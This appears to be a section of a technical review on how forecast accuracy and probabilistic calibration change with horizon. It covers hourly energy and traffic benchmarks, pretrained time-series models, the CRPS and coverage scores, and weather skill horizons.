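| Dataset | Hours 1–96 | Hours 97–192 | Hours 193–336 | Rise, first to last block | Rise in published averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
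| Road traffic | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 9% | 5% |
| Electricity use | 0.174 | 0.194 | 0.219 | 26% | 14% |
| Transformer readings 1 | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.536 | 38% | 23% |
| Transformer readings 2 | 0.292 | 0.464 | 0.483 | 65% | 45% |

In every row, the error grows considerably faster than the published averages suggest. The last row comes closest to a collapse in accuracy, with the error rising 59% between the first four days and the next four and then hardly changing. Theory predicts roughly this pattern for a series whose current state matters for a few days, after which the error levels off near its long-run value. The drop in accuracy probably happened gradually within the first 192 hours, but blocks of 96 hours are too coarse to confirm this.

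The 2018 M4 competition, which predates these benchmarks, also averaged its scores over the whole horizon, which was 48 hours for hourly series. M4 compared each method with a naive baseline, which many later long-horizon benchmarks dropped. Researchers now treat 48 hours as a short-term horizon, so M4's hourly results are mainly of historical interest. Some still use its data with a baseline. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026), for example, divides each model's error by that of a naive forecast, so a value above 1 means the model is less accurate than the naive forecast.

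### Strongly and weakly seasonal series

Traffic and electricity use depend heavily on the hour and the day of the week, and the two datasets in the table with the smallest rises in error are of this kind. If a series mostly repeats, a forecaster can use the pattern to predict next Tuesday almost as well as tomorrow. Load forecasts might therefore lose less accuracy than wind forecasts as the horizon grows, with solar in between because the sun's path is predictable and clouds are not.

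*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tests ten models on solar output, wind output and electricity load in the Texas grid, using five-minute data from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average absolute error, as a percentage of each series' peak value, of TimesFM, Google's pretrained model, after further training on the Texas data.

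| | 60 minutes | 6 hours | 24 hours | 24-hour error relative to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2.13 | 2.58 | 3.71 | 1.7 times |
| Wind | 1.82 | 2.43 | 3.84 | 2.1 times |
| Load | 1.01 | 1.23 | 2.82 | 2.8 times |

Load has the smallest error at every horizon, but its error grows fastest. Its one-hour error is so small that even a small later error is a large multiple of it, so the faster growth doesn't mean that load is harder to forecast than wind. Load's error more than doubles between 6 and 24 hours, but three horizons are too few to tell whether it rose steadily or jumped.

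Some of these figures warrant caution. The dataset's makers calculated the "actual" wind and solar outputs from weather data rather than metering them. For all ten models, the day-ahead error for wind is between 0.13 and 0.17 percentage points above that for solar, although the models' errors range from under 4% to nearly 7%. It is hard to see why the errors for two such different sources would track each other so closely. Za'ter and Hodge write that the lead of the pretrained models over older networks narrows at the 24-hour horizon. Their table shows this for load, but for solar TimesFM's error is 32% below that of an LSTM, an older type of network, at 60 minutes and 45% below at 24 hours. They include no persistence or climatology forecast, so readers cannot convert the errors into skill against a simple rule.

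*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader collection and shows a clearer contrast between types of series. It forecasts 54 energy datasets, most with 15-minute steps, one, two and three days ahead. It divides each model's root-mean-square error by the average size of the values, so 0.05 means a typical miss of about 5%. The table gives the median errors of Chronos-2, Amazon's pretrained model, over all three horizons. In the last column, the model also received calendar information and the weather forecasts available at the time.

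| Type of series | Past values only | With weather and calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Load (national and industrial) | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Electricity market prices | 0.331 | 0.308 |
| Wind and solar output | 0.562 | 0.347 |
| Single households and small groups | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| Balancing services | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The typical error is 4% for national and industrial load and about a third of the price level for prices. Balancing services, the reserve power that operators use to correct sudden mismatches between supply and demand, are so erratic that the typical error is more than twice the average value. These differences are far larger than any effect of the horizon in the other benchmarks. Adding households together also reduced the error steadily, because one family's unpredictable evening has little effect on the total for eighty.

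In the wind and solar row, the median error is 0.562 when models use only past output, and adding weather forecasts cuts it by 38%. How far ahead a model can forecast therefore depends heavily on its inputs. A model given only a wind farm's past output may lose its skill within hours, while one given a weather forecast for the same farm can remain useful for days. Weather forecasts barely improve the results for load and balancing services, probably for opposite reasons: load is already mostly predictable from its own history, and weather is of little use for predicting sudden mismatches between supply and demand.

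Obermeier and colleagues also tested the two best models on four datasets covering load, prices and the local grid, at horizons from 40 to 1,000 steps (ten hours to about ten days at 15-minute intervals). The error rose with the horizon on all four datasets, and it rose earlier and more steeply when the models were given less history. They describe this as the usual growth of uncertainty and report no horizon at which accuracy drops abruptly.

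### Steps and hours

*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the request traffic of software services at Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. The eight neural networks' average absolute errors rose by 15 to 37% when the horizon increased from 48 to 512 steps. The published averages combine 517 hourly test series with 773 that have a value every ten minutes, so they do not show how error changes with the horizon on hourly data alone.

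| Steps | Hourly series | Ten-minute series |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 days | 8 hours |
| 288 | 12 days | 2 days |
| 512 | 21 days | 3.6 days |

The increase of 15 to 37% therefore combines hourly series, whose horizon grows from two days to three weeks, with ten-minute series, whose horizon grows from eight hours to three and a half days. The average could hide a sharp loss of accuracy in one group if accuracy in the other declined gently.

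Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) object to fixed step counts for a related reason. A horizon of 720 steps is 30 days for hourly data and a week and a half for 15-minute data taken only on working days, and possibly neither length matches a decision anyone has to make. In their benchmark, TIME, they chose each dataset's horizons according to its sampling interval and use.

The growth in error is also a poor guide to which model to choose. In Xue and colleagues' results, the error of DLinear, a simple linear model, grew least, by 15%, from 0.345 at 48 steps to 0.396 at 512. Crossformer's error grew by 34%, from 0.237 to 0.317, but Crossformer was more accurate at 512 steps than DLinear was at 48.

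All eight networks probably still beat the baselines at 512 steps. The seasonal naive forecast had an average error of 0.675 over the three horizons. If its error grew with the horizon, as Xue and colleagues report for all their models, it was at least 0.675 at 512 steps, where the worst network had an error of 0.396.

As with the energy data, the type of series mattered more than the horizon. Xue and colleagues measured how strongly each series' variation is concentrated in a few regular cycles. Averaged over all models, the error on irregular series was 82% higher than on regular ones.

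### Skill against persistence

Whether a forecast is useful after its error rises by a third depends on the baseline's error. Suppose the forecast's error rises from 3 at one day to 4 at one week. If the baseline's error at one week is 6, the forecast is still clearly worth having. If the baseline's error is 2.5 throughout, the forecast was already useless at one day. Both cases occur in practice.

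*Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) compares a new model with several established ones on solar and wind data. One hour ahead, every established model did worse than persistence, another name for the naive forecast. Their skill ranged from −0.17 to −0.50, while the new model reached 0.28. A chart of only the established models' errors by horizon might have shown a gradual rise, without showing that they were already worse than persistence at the first hour.

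Soil moisture forecasts give the clearest example of skill falling almost to zero at long horizons. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) combines a simple physical model of soil water with machine learning and measures skill against persistence. The skill is 13.6% at one hour, rises to 27.4% at three hours and falls to 1.2% at one week. Over the same range, the root-mean-square error of persistence grows thirteen-fold.

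Soil moisture hardly changes within an hour, so the last reading is difficult to beat as a forecast. Over a few hours, the model can anticipate changes that persistence, which repeats the last reading, misses. This advantage fades over days and is mostly gone by a week, so beyond some horizon the model is barely worth running.

Skill against persistence can also rise with the horizon. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) tests a model of cloud cover up to 12 hours ahead, on the 20% of cases in which the clouds changed most. The baseline moves the observed clouds with the wind. The model's skill increases throughout the 12 hours because the baseline deteriorates faster than the model. This is a real advantage over the baseline, but it doesn't mean that the model's forecast contains more information about hour 12 than about hour 1. As the first section showed, even a forecast of the long-run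 average gains skill against a naive forecast at distant horizons. A comparison with the usual cloud cover for the place and season would show how much of the model's advantage comes from current information.

### Reported cut-offs

The solar and wind paper comes closest to stating a definite cut-off. At twelve hours ahead, its new model scored about the same on wind as the best established model, and the paper concludes that wind at this range is "near impossible to predict for all models". That doesn't follow from similar scores, since both models may be good. Only a comparison with climatology could show that neither has any skill.

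There is also evidence against a general 12-hour limit. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) describes a weather model whose forecasts of ice on wind farms remain skillful more than two days ahead. The model scored 0.93 on a measure of how well a forecast separates icy periods from ice-free ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Climatology scored 0.86 to 0.87. Icing is not the same as wind speed, but this result, like the 38% improvement from weather inputs in the energy data, suggests that the 12-hour limit comes more from the models and their inputs than from the wind.

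Other researchers define a cut-off in advance. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, defines the "predictability horizon" as the longest horizon, up to seven steps, at which a model still beats persistence. It presents this as a practical criterion and makes no claim about what is predictable in principle.

The rule is easy to apply, but it counts any positive skill, however small, so the soil-moisture model would have a horizon of at least a week with a skill of only 1.2%. It would also give the best possible score to a model that lost to persistence at the first six steps and beat it by luck at the seventh. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) applies a stricter rule used by weather researchers, under which skill ends when a forecast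 no longer beats climatology by a statistically significant margin.

Electricity prices follow daily and weekly patterns but also spike suddenly. A price forecast may therefore capture the usual evening peak for days ahead and still miss the spikes that cost a buyer most. An average error can hide these misses. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM forecast that missed the spikes altogether, although its error was about a third lower than a naive method's.

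None of the four main benchmarks above includes hourly share prices or exchange rates, for which theory suggests a different pattern. If a price behaves like a random walk, a point forecast has no skill over the naive forecast at any horizon, even one hour ahead. Its errors still grow with the horizon, and someone who looked only at the errors could mistake that growth for a loss of skill.

### What these benchmarks can reveal about a cut-off

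An average score can reveal a collapse in accuracy that starts early in the horizon but miss one that starts near the end. If Crossformer's London forecasts had been good for 96 hours and then no better than predicting the overall average, the explained variance over 168 hours would have been about 0.36. It was 0.625, so accuracy did not collapse on that scale between the fourth and seventh day. But if the forecasts had failed only in the last eight hours, the average would have dropped by only about 0.03, which would look like an ordinary gradual decline.

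The short test periods also limit these results. The London test covers about six weeks of one winter. The Alipay test period lasts 23 days, or 552 hours, so all the 512-hour forecasts of the hourly series start within about 40 hours of each other and cover nearly the same three weeks in the summer of 2023. Averages over hundreds of series and thousands of overlapping windows look precise, but an unusual fortnight would affect almost all of them at once. Obermeier and colleagues, whose test period is about 47 days for most series, checked a few longer series and found no notable effect of the season.

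To locate a cut-off, a benchmark would have to report the error for each hour ahead separately, next to the error of a climatology forecast for the same hour. For household electricity, the climatology should be that household's usual consumption at that time of day and week, since a model could beat a weaker baseline just by reproducing the household's routine. The cut-off would still apply only to the models tested and the information they received. A better model, a longer history or a weather forecast could extend it, as the London and wind results suggest.

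## Experiments on both kinds of forecast: do the probabilities stay reliable?

The hourly benchmarks in the previous section scored point forecasts, whose errors mostly grew gradually with the horizon. A probabilistic forecast can be off-centre, as a point forecast can, but its spread can also be too narrow or too wide, and the right spread changes with the horizon. Several research teams have scored both kinds of forecast on the same series, so we can check whether the probabilities stay reliable as the point forecasts become less accurate.

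### Two separate lines of research

*ProbTS* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of neural forecasting models that developers had worked on separately for years. One group, which includes PatchTST and iTransformer, specialised in point forecasts over long horizons. The other, which includes TimeGrad and CSDI, generated full distributions, but its developers had tested these models mainly at horizons no longer than the main cycle of the data, such as 24 hours for hourly series.

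When Zhang and colleagues ran both groups at short and long horizons, each group lost its advantage outside its usual range of horizons. The probabilistic models did much worse at long horizons even on CRPS, the score for whole distributions. A later paper, *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Madhusudhanan, Klötergens and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of the size of the reversal. On 15-minute readings from an electricity transformer, CSDI had a CRPS of 0.140 over 24 steps, better than the 0.234 for PatchTST with a simple normal distribution around its forecast. Over 720 steps, CSDI scored 0.448 and PatchTST 0.304.

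A probabilistic model can score worse than a point forecast on CRPS, even though CRPS is a probabilistic score, because it also depends on where the distribution is centred. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The correct distribution has an average CRPS of 0.56, and a point forecast at the correct centre has 0.80. A distribution with the correct spread but a centre off by 1 has 0.84, which is worse than the point forecast.

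Zhang and colleagues trace the long-range failures to how the models produce and scale their forecasts. TimeGrad forecasts one step at a time and feeds each result back in, so its errors accumulate, especially in series with a strong trend. CSDI forecasts all the steps together, but it ran into memory limits and learned less efficiently as the horizon grew. When the researchers rescaled each stretch of input by its own mean and spread, as long-range point models usually do, most of the step-by-step models improved considerably, and one beat PatchTST on a set of hourly transformer readings. Rescaling made results worse on road traffic, which has strong cycles and little trend.

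### Fitting the centre first

Most probabilistic networks learn the centre and the spread together by minimising log loss. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, an outcome $y$ corrects the mean during training in proportion to $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$. An error of 2 corrects the mean 16 times as strongly where the predicted standard deviation is 1 as where it is 4. The network therefore learns the mean poorly in noisy stretches, and long horizons contain a lot of noise.

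Madhusudhanan and colleagues avoid this by training in two stages. Their method, TORF, first trains a network called SimpleTM to make point forecasts by minimising squared error, and then freezes it. A second network learns the distribution of the errors around those forecasts. This distribution can take many shapes but must be symmetric around zero, so the mean of the final forecast always equals the original point forecast.

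The table gives the CRPS of TORF and three alternatives on the transformer readings and on exchange rates. K²VAE is the strongest earlier probabilistic model in the paper's comparison, and the two normal-distribution models use the same SimpleTM network as TORF.

| Method | Transformer, 96 steps | Transformer, 336 steps | Exchange rates, 96 steps | Exchange rates, 336 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
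| K²VAE | 0.236 | 0.270 | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| Normal distribution, mean and spread trained together | 0.243 | 0.330 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Normal distribution, trained in two stages | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| TORF | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.020 | 0.038 |

On the transformer readings, training the two stages separately cut the CRPS by 13% at 96 steps and by 25% at 336. TORF's more flexible shape reduced it by only about another 1%. On exchange rates, all three SimpleTM versions were within a few percent of each other at both horizons, so joint training doesn't always make the forecasts worse.

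Joint training also made the spread worse. At 336 steps on the transformer readings, the jointly trained model had a CRPS of 0.330 and a normalised absolute error of 0.349. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so the model's distribution scored only 5% better than its mean alone. The two-stage normal distribution scored 21% better than its mean.

TORF's scores worsened with the horizon but did not collapse. From 96 to 720 steps, its CRPS rose by a third on the transformer readings, to 0.279, and tripled on exchange rates, to 0.059. The CRPS for a random walk would grow by a factor of about 2.7 over the same range, so the exchange-rate result is close to the growth expected in theory for a price. On all nine long-range datasets, the CRPS at the longest horizon was 16 to 26% below the absolute error of the central forecast, so the distributions still improved on the point forecasts,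 even where those had become much less accurate.

At that horizon TORF beat K²VAE on absolute error on all nine datasets and on CRPS on seven. One of its two losses on CRPS, on electricity use, is doubtful. K²VAE's published CRPS there is 0.057, but Madhusudhanan and colleagues got about 0.087 when they reran its code, and TORF's 0.081 would beat that. The published CRPS is also less than half of K²VAE's absolute error of 0.117, while for a correct normal distribution CRPS is about 71% of absolute error.

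TORF can't correct a poor point forecast, because it leaves the centre of the forecast unchanged. On 24-hour solar forecasts, SimpleTM was weaker than K²VAE, and TORF did worse on both scores. TORF also assumes symmetric errors, which is doubtful for quantities such as rainfall. It treats the errors at different steps as independent, so its forecasts can't be used to answer questions about a whole period without further modelling.

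### When the two scores disagree

*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) gives paired scores at three horizons for three datasets from TIME, a benchmark by Qiao and colleagues that sets horizons to suit each dataset. The table shows the results for Amazon's Chronos-2. The scaled error is the absolute error of the median forecast divided by the average change from one step to the next.

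| Dataset | Horizons | Scaled error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian solar output, hourly | 1, 3 and 7 days | 0.57, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.258, 0.225, 0.210 |
| Coastal measurements, every 20 minutes | 3 hours, 1 day and 3 days | 0.48, 0.99, 1.40 | 0.0019, 0.0041, 0.0055 |
| CPHL, hourly | 1 day, 1 week and 2 weeks | 1.19, 1.78, 2.07 | 0.220, 0.305, 0.356 |

Both scores worsened with the horizon on the last two datasets. On solar output, the point forecasts became slightly worse while the CRPS improved by 19%. The CRPS also improved for all five models that Wen and colleagues compared. In theory, however, the best possible forecast of a given hour cannot get better when it is made further ahead, so these results do not show that solar probabilities improve with the horizon.

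The likely cause is the way benchmarks normalise CRPS. They divide the total loss by the sum of the absolute outcomes in the test windows, so larger outcomes can lower the score even if the loss doesn't shrink. If a model's loss is 10 units when average output is 40, it scores 0.25. The same loss in sunnier windows with an average output of 50 scores 0.20. The score also depends on the zero point of the scale. A loss of 1 degree on a 20 °C day scores 0.05, but the same loss in kelvin scores 0.003. The tiny CRPS values in the coastal row therefore don't mean those forecasts were a hundred times better than the solar ones. These scores can rank models on the same dataset at the same horizon, but comparing them between datasets or horizons is risky.

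Dividing by a baseline's score instead creates a different problem. Across 97 test cases in another benchmark, GIFT-Eval, one of Wen and colleagues' models had a point error relative to the seasonal naive forecast that rose from 0.70 at short horizons to 0.76 at long ones, while its relative CRPS fell from 0.51 to 0.46. This may not mean that probabilities keep their skill for longer than point forecasts, because the short and long groups contain different datasets, and the seasonal naive forecast may simply have a distribution that gets worse quickly. Data on household electricity support the second explanation.

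### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

CRPS is also a weak test of whether the spread is right. In the earlier example with a normally distributed outcome, a forecaster with the correct centre but half the correct spread has an average CRPS 8% above the best possible value, yet the 80% interval contains the outcome 48% of the time. With double the correct spread, the average CRPS is 16% above the best possible value and the interval contains the outcome 99% of the time. To check whether the interval is reliable, we have to count how often it contains the outcome, which is called its coverage.

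Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, tested both kinds of forecast on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Every week for almost a year, 24 forecasting set-ups predicted each home's total electricity use for each of the next 30 days. The table shows the results over the first week for five of the set-ups. The scaled error and the scaled CRPS use the same divisor, so they are directly comparable.

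| Method | Scaled error | Scaled CRPS | Coverage of 80% interval | Interval width (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.673 | 0.528 | 78% | 16.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.683 | 0.543 | 82% | 18.9 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.688 | 0.564 | 74% | 16.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.861 | 0.696 | 86% | 25.7 |
| Naive | 0.859 | 0.814 | 96% | 42.6 |

The two naive methods had the same point error, so the difference between their CRPS values comes from the distributions. The naive method assumes that use follows a random walk, so its intervals widen with the square root of the horizon and are about five and a half times as wide on day 30 as on day 1. Household use is noisy from day to day, but its underlying level drifts slowly, so the uncertainty grows much less than a random walk implies. Over 30 days, the naive method's 80% intervals contained 99% of outcomes and its CRPS was 42% above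 the seasonal naive method's, although their point errors were still equal.

The seasonal naive method's intervals also widen with the horizon, which makes any model compared with it look better on CRPS. Chronos-2's point error rose from 75% of the baseline's on the first day to 81% over 30 days. Its CRPS was 72% of the baseline's on the first day, 76% over a week and 75% over 30 days. So on the same homes, the lead in point accuracy kept shrinking while the lead in CRPS levelled off, probably in part because the baseline's distribution got worse.

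Other methods had the opposite problem. DeepAR, a neural network that Neupane supplied with weather data, had 80% intervals that contained 78% of outcomes on day 1 but only 52% on day 30, because the intervals did not widen as the uncertainty grew. If the misses on day 30 fall equally on both sides, electricity use exceeds the top of the interval about one day in four, instead of one day in ten. A network operator who sized a transformer by that upper limit would overload it more than twice as often as planned.

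The weather record in this example appears to contain the same year of data three times, and the last copy covers almost the whole test period. DeepAR was therefore probably using the wrong weather, which may explain part of its failure. The failure is still realistic, because a model that relies on an input can still produce confident forecasts when that input is wrong. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and similar pretrained models did much better without weather data, with coverage between 73% and 84% at every lead day.

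Forecasts with good average coverage can also do badly in a particular week. The error of Neupane's best combination of models was 0.49 on the scaled measure on 24 November 2024, and 1.17 a week later, when the heating season began abruptly. Every other model missed the change too. Neupane points out that forecasts matter most to an operator during sudden changes like this.

### Why the spread fails to grow

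Many pretrained models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, the software adds the first forecast to the record and runs the model again. If it adds only the median, the second run treats the median as an observation, and the uncertainty starts again from its one-step level.

For the hourly meter, a perfect one-hour model that is fed its own medians as inputs would keep the one-hour standard deviation of 0.44 at every horizon, although the correct value is 0.59 at two hours and 0.96 at twelve. Its point forecasts would all be exactly right, but its 80% intervals would contain 66% of outcomes at two hours and 44% at twelve.

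In *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models and two older methods on six datasets, including hourly reviews, daily shop sales and glucose readings. They measured the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The gap grew with the horizon, but on several datasets it stayed close to or below 5 percentage points for the pretrained models even 64 steps ahead. The older methods, ARIMA and the N-BEATS network, had larger gaps at all horizons. On monthly patent data, every method was overconfident and badly calibrated.

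All the models that fed their forecasts back in as input were overconfident at longer horizons. Models that forecast in blocks of 16 steps were more overconfident than those that used blocks of 64 or 128. Repeatedly feeding back random draws from the forecast distribution helped, because this carries the uncertainty forward. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole period in one run, tended to be better calibrated and needed much less compute. A user who needs long-range probabilities should therefore check how far ahead the model forecasts in a single run, since accuracy scores may not reveal overconfidence.

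Adler and colleagues also show that a common stand-in for CRPS can be misleading about calibration. On the glucose data, the stand-in ranked ARIMA as the best-calibrated method because the stand-in closely followed point accuracy, but the direct measure of calibration ranked ARIMA lower.

### Tests on artificial series

Another weakness of real benchmarks is that a pretrained model may have been trained on the test data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models had never appeared in any model's training data. They avoided the problem by testing Google's TimesFM-3 on 7,200 new series that they generated from nine known processes.

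Before running any forecasts, they predicted that TimesFM-3's intervals would be too narrow, and more so at longer horizons. This was wrong over 12 steps, where the 80% intervals contained 79% of outcomes at the first step and 81% over all twelve. In a later test with 48 steps, coverage fell slightly, from 78.8% to 76.0% at the later steps. Coverage for AutoARIMA, a standard statistical method that selects its own settings, fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

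The models failed more badly on one process, whose series rise along an S-shaped curve and then level off, as sales of a new product might. Between steps 25 and 48, the true level stayed flat, but all three pretrained models in the test forecast a decline. The whole distribution moves with its centre, so even with a spread of the usual width, a user would have seen a high probability of a fall that was not coming.

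TimesFM-3's coverage also varied widely between processes and series lengths. In the 12-step test, it ranged from 58% to 92%, and coverage below the target in some cases offset coverage above it in others when averaged. On series with a sudden jump in level, the statistical methods' intervals contained 97 to almost 100% of outcomes, because the jump inflated their estimates of the usual variation. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89%, so its distribution was more useful on those series.

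### Errors that cancel in the average

The same cancelling can happen between horizons. Suppose a model's 80% intervals contain 90% of outcomes on day 1 and 70% on day 30. The average over the two days is 80%, although neither interval is right. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests for this effect with 14 pretrained models and 55 datasets. Calibration errors were on average 40% larger when calculated separately for each step than when pooled over all steps. For TiRex, the pooled error was 5.0 percentage points, in line with Adler and colleagues' results, but the step-by-step error was 8.0. The tests covered short horizons, and the difference grew as the horizon got longer.

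Some models were far off even in the pooled figures. Sundial's 80% intervals, for example, contained only 40% of outcomes. Relabelling the stated probabilities corrects such errors fairly easily. On one set of daily traffic data, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of later outcomes, and relabelling raised this to 91%.

But one relabelling for all horizons can't correct errors that differ between them. In the example above, narrowing the intervals to fix day 1 would make day 30 worse. The paper proves that after any such correction, the step-by-step error is still at least half the original difference between the step-by-step and pooled errors. In the experiments, relabelling reduced the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step error by only 19%. Correcting each horizon separately would make more sense, though it leaves fewer past forecasts for estimating each correction.

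Errors on high and low forecasts can also cancel, which matters to anyone who acts at a threshold. When Moirai-Small, another pretrained model, predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. These forecasts were too high, but opposite errors on cleaner days made the overall calibration look good. A city that restricts traffic when the predicted probability of high pollution passes a threshold would act too often. Relabelling all the forecasts at once barely changed the pattern.

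These calibration results mostly cover quantiles between 10% and 90%, the only ones TimesFM-3 provides. They leave out the 2 to 5% chances that a fruit grower's decision about frost protection depends on.

### The best score and the wrong stock

Ebrahim and colleagues' test of irregular demand shows that a forecast with a good average score can still lead to a poor decision. In this artificial process, customers want an item in 30% of periods and, when they do, want 5 units on average. Demand is independent from one period to the next.

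TimesFM-3's median forecast had an absolute error 22 to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method. But forecasting zero for every period did even better, because the median demand is zero. A shop that chose its stock to minimize absolute error would therefore stock nothing. The mean, 1.5 units, isn't much more helpful. If a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit, the shop should stock the 90% quantile, which is 6 units.

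TimesFM-3's quantiles scored about 15% better than those of the statistical methods, whose normal distributions gave some probability to negative demand. However, the quantiles of the item's own past demand scored slightly better than TimesFM-3's at every series length. A shop could calculate its 6 units from that past demand without any model.

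## Forecasts issued in advance: weather weeks ahead, politics years ahead

Forecasts submitted before the event avoid the main weakness of tests on past data, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Weather forecasters have a public record of such probabilistic forecasts for three to four weeks ahead, and political experts have a smaller one for 5 to 25 years ahead.

### The forecast skill horizon

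Weather services generally stop publishing a temperature for each day somewhere between ten days and two weeks ahead. Beyond that, they publish the probability that a weekly or monthly average will fall in each of several categories, as NOAA does. The main reason is that errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere grow, and errors in the smallest features grow fastest and spread to larger ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that this error growth would limit forecasts to about 16.8 days, even if the initial error were tiny.

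*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) measures the forecast skill horizon of ECMWF's ensemble, the lead time at which its average CRPS stops being significantly lower than climatology's. The study used 107 forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 runs reaching 32 days ahead. Buizza and Leutbecher first subtracted the model's typical error for each place, season and lead time, estimated from reruns covering the previous 20 years. The table gives the horizons, in days, for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level.

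| Region | Single moment | 2-day average | 8-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere | 23 | 25 | More than 28 |
| Southern Hemisphere | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Tropics | 22 | 26 | More than 28 |

The lead time of an average is the middle of its window, so an 8-day average at 25 days covers days 21 to 29. Most of these horizons are longer than Lorenz's estimate. Buizza and Leutbecher accept the mechanism behind that estimate, but attribute part of the extra range to slower parts of the climate system, such as the ocean.

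Forecasts for a particular day may stop being useful before they reach a horizon of 23 days. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, warn that skill close to the horizon is very small and that few users may be able to exploit it. They put the horizon at less than ten days for very detailed forecasts and at up to a year for monthly sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific.

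The measured horizon depends on the amount of data as well as on the weather. When Buizza and Leutbecher used only 28 forecasts spread over the year, the horizon for a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns in the Northern Hemisphere fell from about 21 days to 18.5. The forecasts came from the same system, but a smaller sample makes it harder to tell slight skill from none.

Correcting the model's typical error had a much larger effect. Without the correction, the horizon for single-moment temperatures in the tropics fell from 22 days to 12.5, and for 8-day averages from more than 28 days to 6.5. Averaging reduces random scatter but not a constant error, so bias reduces a model's advantage more for averages than for single moments.

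Buizza and Leutbecher also scored a single model run. For the same pressure patterns, its horizon was 17 days in the Northern Hemisphere, against 22 for the ensemble, and 21.5 days in the Southern Hemisphere, against 19. These figures don't compare point and probabilistic forecasts fairly, because the baseline for the single run was one randomly chosen past state, which is much easier to beat than the long-run average. A single run is also a poor point forecast at long range. In the hourly meter series, one simulated run has a larger squared error than the long-run average from the fourth hour on, while the best point forecast never does.

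Later work broadly supports the 2015 estimates. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* reports similar horizons for an AI model, but adds that they depend on how one constructs the climatological baseline. It also reports that existing physics-based ensembles routinely do much worse than climatology at long lead times, when they should match it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI models built for shorter ranges often become less accurate than climatology after about ten days.

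How far ahead a forecast stays skilful also varies from one forecast to the next. Chu et al. (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, simulated errors that grow partly at random and recorded when each forecast's error crossed a fixed threshold. The crossing times had a long upper tail, so some forecasts stayed skilful for an unusually long time. The average horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long today's forecast will stay skilful.

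### What averaging over a week contributes

A weekly probability forecast differs from a daily temperature forecast in both the quantity it predicts and the form it takes. To separate the two effects, suppose a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, due perhaps to a warm sea nearby, stays the same for weeks and has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The fast part comes from passing weather, changes independently each day and has a standard deviation of 3 °C. Three weeks ahead, a forecaster might know the slow part exactly and nothing about the fast part.

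In a weekly average, the seven fast parts largely cancel, and the variance of the fast part falls from 9 to about 1.3. The slow part keeps its variance of 1.

| | Single day | Weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the long-run average | 3.16 °C | 1.51 °C |
| Typical error of the best point forecast | 3.00 °C | 1.13 °C |
| Skill of the point forecast | 5% | 25% |
| RPSS of the correct probabilities for five equally likely classes | 0.06 | 0.27 |
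| Chance of the warmest fifth if the slow part is +1 °C | 29% | 41% |

Averaging over a week raises the skill of both point and probabilistic forecasts nearly fivefold. Both rely on the same knowledge of the slowly changing part of the weather, so the higher skill of weekly forecasts is not evidence that probabilistic forecasts stay skillful at longer horizons than point forecasts.

The example exaggerates the gain because real weather persists from one day to the next. If the fast part had a correlation of 0.7 between successive days, less of it would average out over a week, and the weekly point forecast would have a skill of about 9%.

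Averaging helps even less when a series has no slowly changing part. Li and Stechmann (2022), in *Systematic assessment of the effects of space averaging and time averaging*, tested averaging on forecasts from the main US global weather model. They centred each window on the target date, because a window that only reaches backwards includes earlier days, which are easier to forecast, and so overstates the benefit of averaging. For rain three days ahead, lengthening the window from one day to six raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from about 0.5 to 0.6. Averaging over a circle 450 km across had the same effect.

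To explain the modest gain, they analysed a series with a single time scale, like the hourly meter. The correlation between its present and future values fades over 3.8 days, and by their formula weekly averaging lengthens this to about 6.4 days. The averaged series looks much smoother, but its present value would still explain only about 0.002% of the variance of the average for a week centred 22 days ahead.

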